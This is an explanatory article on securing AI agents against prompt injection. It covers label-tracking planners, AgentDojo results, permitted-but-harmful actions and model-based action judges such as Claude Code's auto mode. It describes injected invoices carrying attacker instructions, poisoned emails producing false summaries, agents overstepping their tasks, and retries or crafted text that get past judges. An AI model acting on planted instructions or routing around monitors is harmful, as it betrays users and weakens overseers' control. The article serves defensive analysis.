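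SPA stores each label with its data. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

1. On Monday, SPA stores the invoice's contents, their label and a short description. The planner wrote the description before the agent retrieved the invoice, so the attacker could not influence it.
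2. On Tuesday, the planner receives the description but not the contents. It can tell that there is a stored invoice from Acme without reading the malicious instruction.
3. The planner writes a plan with one step that retrieves the invoice and another that pays it. Retrieval restores Monday's label, so the account number is still untrusted.
4. The checker compares this label with the payment tool's policy. If the tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan before the agent makes any payment.

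The checker would also reject Acme's genuine account number if it came from an equally untrusted source. As in the meeting task, the agent needs untrusted information to do what the user wants.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version in which tasks span several requests. With label checks on, a fixed attack succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ.

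| Benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Most of the drop came from the rule that untrusted tool results may not reach actions that require trusted data, so the figures do not isolate the effect of stopping implicit flows. Label checks had a much smaller effect on the reuse of stored data. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them.

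### Harm that the policy permits

Even with correct labels and a monitor that catches every forbidden call, an agent can do harm through calls that the policy allows. Suppose a FIDES user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The planner has the quarantined model extract the amount, then passes the hidden result to the payment tool. If the agreed price was $1,450 but the invoice lists $4,150, because the supplier is dishonest or someone swapped two digits, the agent pays the wrong amount.

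The payment policy in the AgentDojo tests would have allowed this. Costa and colleagues required that the decision to pay come from a trusted context, but ignored the labels on the amount and the account number. A developer could also require the amount to be trusted, but the agent could then pay only amounts supplied by the user or another trusted source.

A spending limit is less restrictive. A limit of $2,000 would stop the $4,150 payment but allow one of $1,950. It would cap the overpayment at $550 but would not establish how much the user owes.

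A misleading summary is harder to limit because it has no amount to cap. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions don't stop an injection whose only effect is text, such as a poisoned document that causes an agent to write a misleading summary. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

The attacks that Costa and colleagues excluded from their AgentDojo results include both permitted actions and misleading text. For example, the policy allowed the agent to post a link-free message to a Slack channel whose members were all entitled to the information. In the Travel workplace, AgentDojo still counted 14 injections as successful under strict hiding and policy checks, where the planner never reads untrusted text, and Costa and colleagues excluded all 14.

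They reply that a developer could tighten the policy to block many of these actions. The developer could also withhold all text labelled untrusted, but they acknowledge that this could make the agent much less useful. Marking such text for the user would limit the agent less, but an assistant that summarises outside email would put the same warning on almost every answer, and users would probably stop noticing it.

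### Rules about meaning and purpose

A check on a tool call can compare an amount with a limit or a recipient with a list, but it cannot determine whether the Project X summary is fair, because that depends on what the emails mean and what the manager needs to know. Software that could judge this would have to understand the emails, so in practice it would be another language model.

Many ordinary instructions require judgement. A user may ask an agent to delete old files but keep anything still useful, or to answer a complaint without admitting liability. A policy can make the deletion reversible or hold the reply as a draft, but a model or a person must decide which files are useful and whether the reply admits liability.

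This is a reason to restrain the model through prompts and training. An instruction to mention conflicting reports, and not to let one email override the others, could make a false Project X summary less likely. The instruction wouldn't guarantee this, and the attacker who wrote the planted email can try to mislead the model's judgement too. But outside enforcement can't guarantee protection from this harm either, unless the developer forbids summaries of untrusted email, so even a partial improvement is worth having.

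The model's judgement also matters when the user is the source of the harm. A user might ask for a threatening message to a colleague. The request is trusted, and a rule about recipients would allow the message if the colleague is on the permitted list, but the model can refuse to write it.

A second model, separate from the one that runs the agent, can judge the agent's work by comparing a summary with its sources, or a proposed action with the user's request. Ordinary software can then block anything the second model rejects.

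### How well models judge actions

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour, in which Claude goes beyond its task. It wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but harmless commands are far more common than overeager ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are overeager. Auto mode would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless commands, so only about one block in six would be justified. Users who override blocks would usually be right, which could make them careless again.

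Retries weaken the protection further. If an agent tries another route after each block, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts succeeds 61% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that recognises one version of an action may recognise the next. Even so, the chance of a harmful action getting through during a task can be much higher than the chance on a single attempt. The 83% figure also covers only agents that overstep on their own. It does not cover attackers who write text to fool the judge, which NVIDIA's testers did successfully.

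Models may judge better when ordinary software first gathers the relevant evidence. In a second test, Cai and colleagues gave another model the 203 cases that NeuroTaint had flagged. For each case, the model received the untrusted text, the resulting tool call and the evidence connecting them, and decided whether the call was unsafe enough to block.

| Reviewing model | Real cases blocked, out of 187 | False alarms blocked, out of 16 |
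|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 |

The stronger reviewers kept most of the real cases and removed nearly all of NeuroTaint's false alarms. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. But the test favoured the reviewers, because they were instructed to treat the benchmark's harmless test markers as sensitive data, and the attacks targeted the agent, not the reviewer.

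In the same study, the share of influence scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1-mini. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often resisted the attack before reaching the risky call. Some attacks still got through, so they recommend combining stronger models with tracking.

### Lowering the chance and capping the damage

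Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown as agents have gained ability and access. The model's own restraint mainly lowers the likelihood of failure, and outside enforcement caps the damage.

A rough calculation shows how they combine. Let *p* be the chance that an agent attempts a harmful action during a task, *m* the share of such attempts that a judge misses, and *D* the damage each missed attempt causes. The expected damage per task is

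*p* × *m* × *D*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1% and *m* is 17%. In 10,000 tasks, the agent would make an average of ten harmful attempts, of which 1.7 would get past the judge. If each of those destroyed a database worth $1 million, the expected loss would be $1.7 million. If a sandbox confined the agent to a folder that costs $500 to restore, the expected loss would be $850. Halving either *p* or *m* would halve the loss in both cases.

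The probabilities may not hold during an attack, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge, and *m* could then be much higher than in ordinary use. The sandbox's cap on *D* does not depend on either model, as long as the sandbox works and its policy is correct. For harms that the policy permits, such as a false summary, the developer can reduce the loss only by improving the models or adding human review.

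A strong boundary allows a developer to supervise the agent less closely. Anthropic offers a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. Where no such boundary is available, safety depends more on the model's judgement, and Anthropic built auto mode for that situation. Sometimes neither layer is enough, and in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it could do too much damage. Anthropic expects to release models of similar ability more widely as safeguards improve.

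For the Project X task, a developer could fix the recipient with a token and use labels to keep unrelated private mail out of the message. The developer could also instruct the agent's model to report disagreements between the emails, and have a second model check the summary against the emails before the agent sends it. If the planted email fooled both models, the manager would receive a false report, but the attacker would not receive the user's mail.

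One layer can also interfere with another. Many companies run security software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also keeps this software out, so it cannot inspect what the agent does inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that isolates an agent therefore needs another way to observe it, particularly to catch harmful actions that its policy allows.
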